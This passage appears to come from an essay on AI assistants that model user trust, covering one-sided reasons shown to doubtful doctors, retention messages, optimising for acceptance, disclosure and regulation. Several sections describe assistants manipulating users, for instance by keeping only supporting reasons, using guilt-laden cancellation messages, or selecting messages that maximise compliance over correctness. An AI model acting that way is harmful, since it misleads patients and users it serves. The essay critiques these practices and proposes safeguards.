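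The objection is that the system withholds relevant evidence from the people it is trying to persuade. The doubtful doctor may not have noticed the tonsil pain and may have rejected the diagnosis only because the assistant was wrong yesterday. A one-sided argument could then talk her into a mistake. Robert Noggle's account of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, covers influence that makes people pay too much attention to something less relevant. A selection of true reasons could do that. The objection is stronger for a product that uses only the supporting half of the design, because it only pushes users towards acceptance.

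A natural reply is to make both sets of reasons available on request. Srinivasan and Thomason cite research on systems that reveal details gradually or when users ask for them. The doubtful doctor would see the supporting reasons first, with a button labelled "Reasons against". Nothing would then be secret, and choosing what to show first would be more like a colleague choosing where to begin.

This resolves the objection about concealment but only partly resolves the one about imbalance, because many people won't press the button, just as participants in the citation experiment rarely checked the links. For a diagnosis, it would be safer to show the strongest reason on each side in one line and leave the rest for the button. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test this version, and it might lose some of the benefit they found, but that loss would be acceptable where missing a counter-reason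 could harm a patient.

### What the provider gains

Companies usually earn more when people use their assistants more, so they have a stronger motive to correct undertrust than overtrust. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies forms of emotional manipulation by AI. It distinguishes a system's stated purpose, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping a customer. A message shown to someone about to cancel a subscription could serve both purposes: "I've learned a lot from our work together, and I'd hate for you to lose that."

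A commercial motive alone doesn't make a message manipulative. The maker of a good diagnostic tool profits when doctors learn how good it is, and the doctors benefit too. Some companies also have reason to fear overtrust. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that the developer of an assistant for clinicians might be liable if clinicians rely on it too much.

What a company chooses to measure probably matters more than its motive. In the last section's example, users accepted 55 recommendations after intervention A, 58 after C and 70 after B. B left users unable to tell right advice from wrong, but a program that kept whichever message led to the most acceptances would choose it, even if nobody at the company wanted that result. Freel and colleagues raise the same concern about systems trained by trial and error to maximise trust or compliance, and recommend auditing what such systems optimise.

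A company can guard against this by choosing messages based on how often users accept right advice and reject wrong advice, ignoring renewals and time spent. It should also be willing to use messages that lower trust, because its claim to be calibrating trust isn't very convincing if its software reassures doubtful users but never warns those who trust it too much.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* adds that how serious manipulation is depends on the user's vulnerability, whether the result can be undone, and differences in power. The same reassuring line could be a minor annoyance in a film recommendation but a serious wrong in advice to a frightened patient about surgery.

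### Telling users that the system estimates their trust

Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to disclose that an assistant is modelling the user's trust. They warn that others could use such a model to mislead or manipulate people, which they say they don't condone. A system that detects when someone is doubtful can use that moment to offer evidence or to apply pressure.

A line in the terms of service wouldn't be much of a disclosure. A more useful one would appear beside the advice and let the user change what happens:

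> This assistant uses your trust ratings to decide which reasons to show first. Your last rating was 3 out of 10, so you're seeing reasons for its advice. You can also see the reasons against it, or turn this feature off.

Disclosure might change how the feature works. Some users would give low ratings to get more reasons, which would make the ratings less accurate but give those users more control. Others might resent the monitoring and trust the assistant less. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't compare people who knew how the system used their ratings with people who didn't, so their results don't show whether the benefit would remain after disclosure.

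Disclosure matters even more when a system infers trust from behaviour, because the user hasn't knowingly told it anything. A doctor who rates her trust at 3 has at least chosen to answer. If the assistant estimates her trust from her tone of voice or the time she takes to reply, she can't correct a wrong estimate that she doesn't know about. A simpler design would skip the estimate and ask, "Would you like reasons for this advice, reasons against it, or both?", but the most distrustful users may ignore the question.

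Disclosing a tactic also does not always excuse it. Klenk describes subscription services that make cancelling slow and tiring. Customers can see what is happening, but it still wears them down. An assistant that announced, "I'll keep asking until you agree," would be just as manipulative as one that kept asking without saying so.

### Where regulation might look

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Klenk identifies manipulation as one of its explicit targets. Freel and colleagues point out that the Act classifies risk mainly by the area in which people use a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework instead considers the specific use and its possible effects. Freel and colleagues argue that a system in a supposedly low-risk area could still distort users' trust through the order of its answers or the way it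 displays confidence, so regulators should also assess how systems interact with people.

The argument is plausible, but their experiment supports it only to a limited extent, because no comparisons were significant in the lower-stakes social media setting. Their proposal for tamper-proof, chronological logs is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. For the radiologist's 14 scans, such a log would show that the assistant had put its least certain answers first. To find out whether this order was meant to benefit patients or the assistant's reputation, an auditor would also need the company's records of which orders it tried and what result it was trying to improve.
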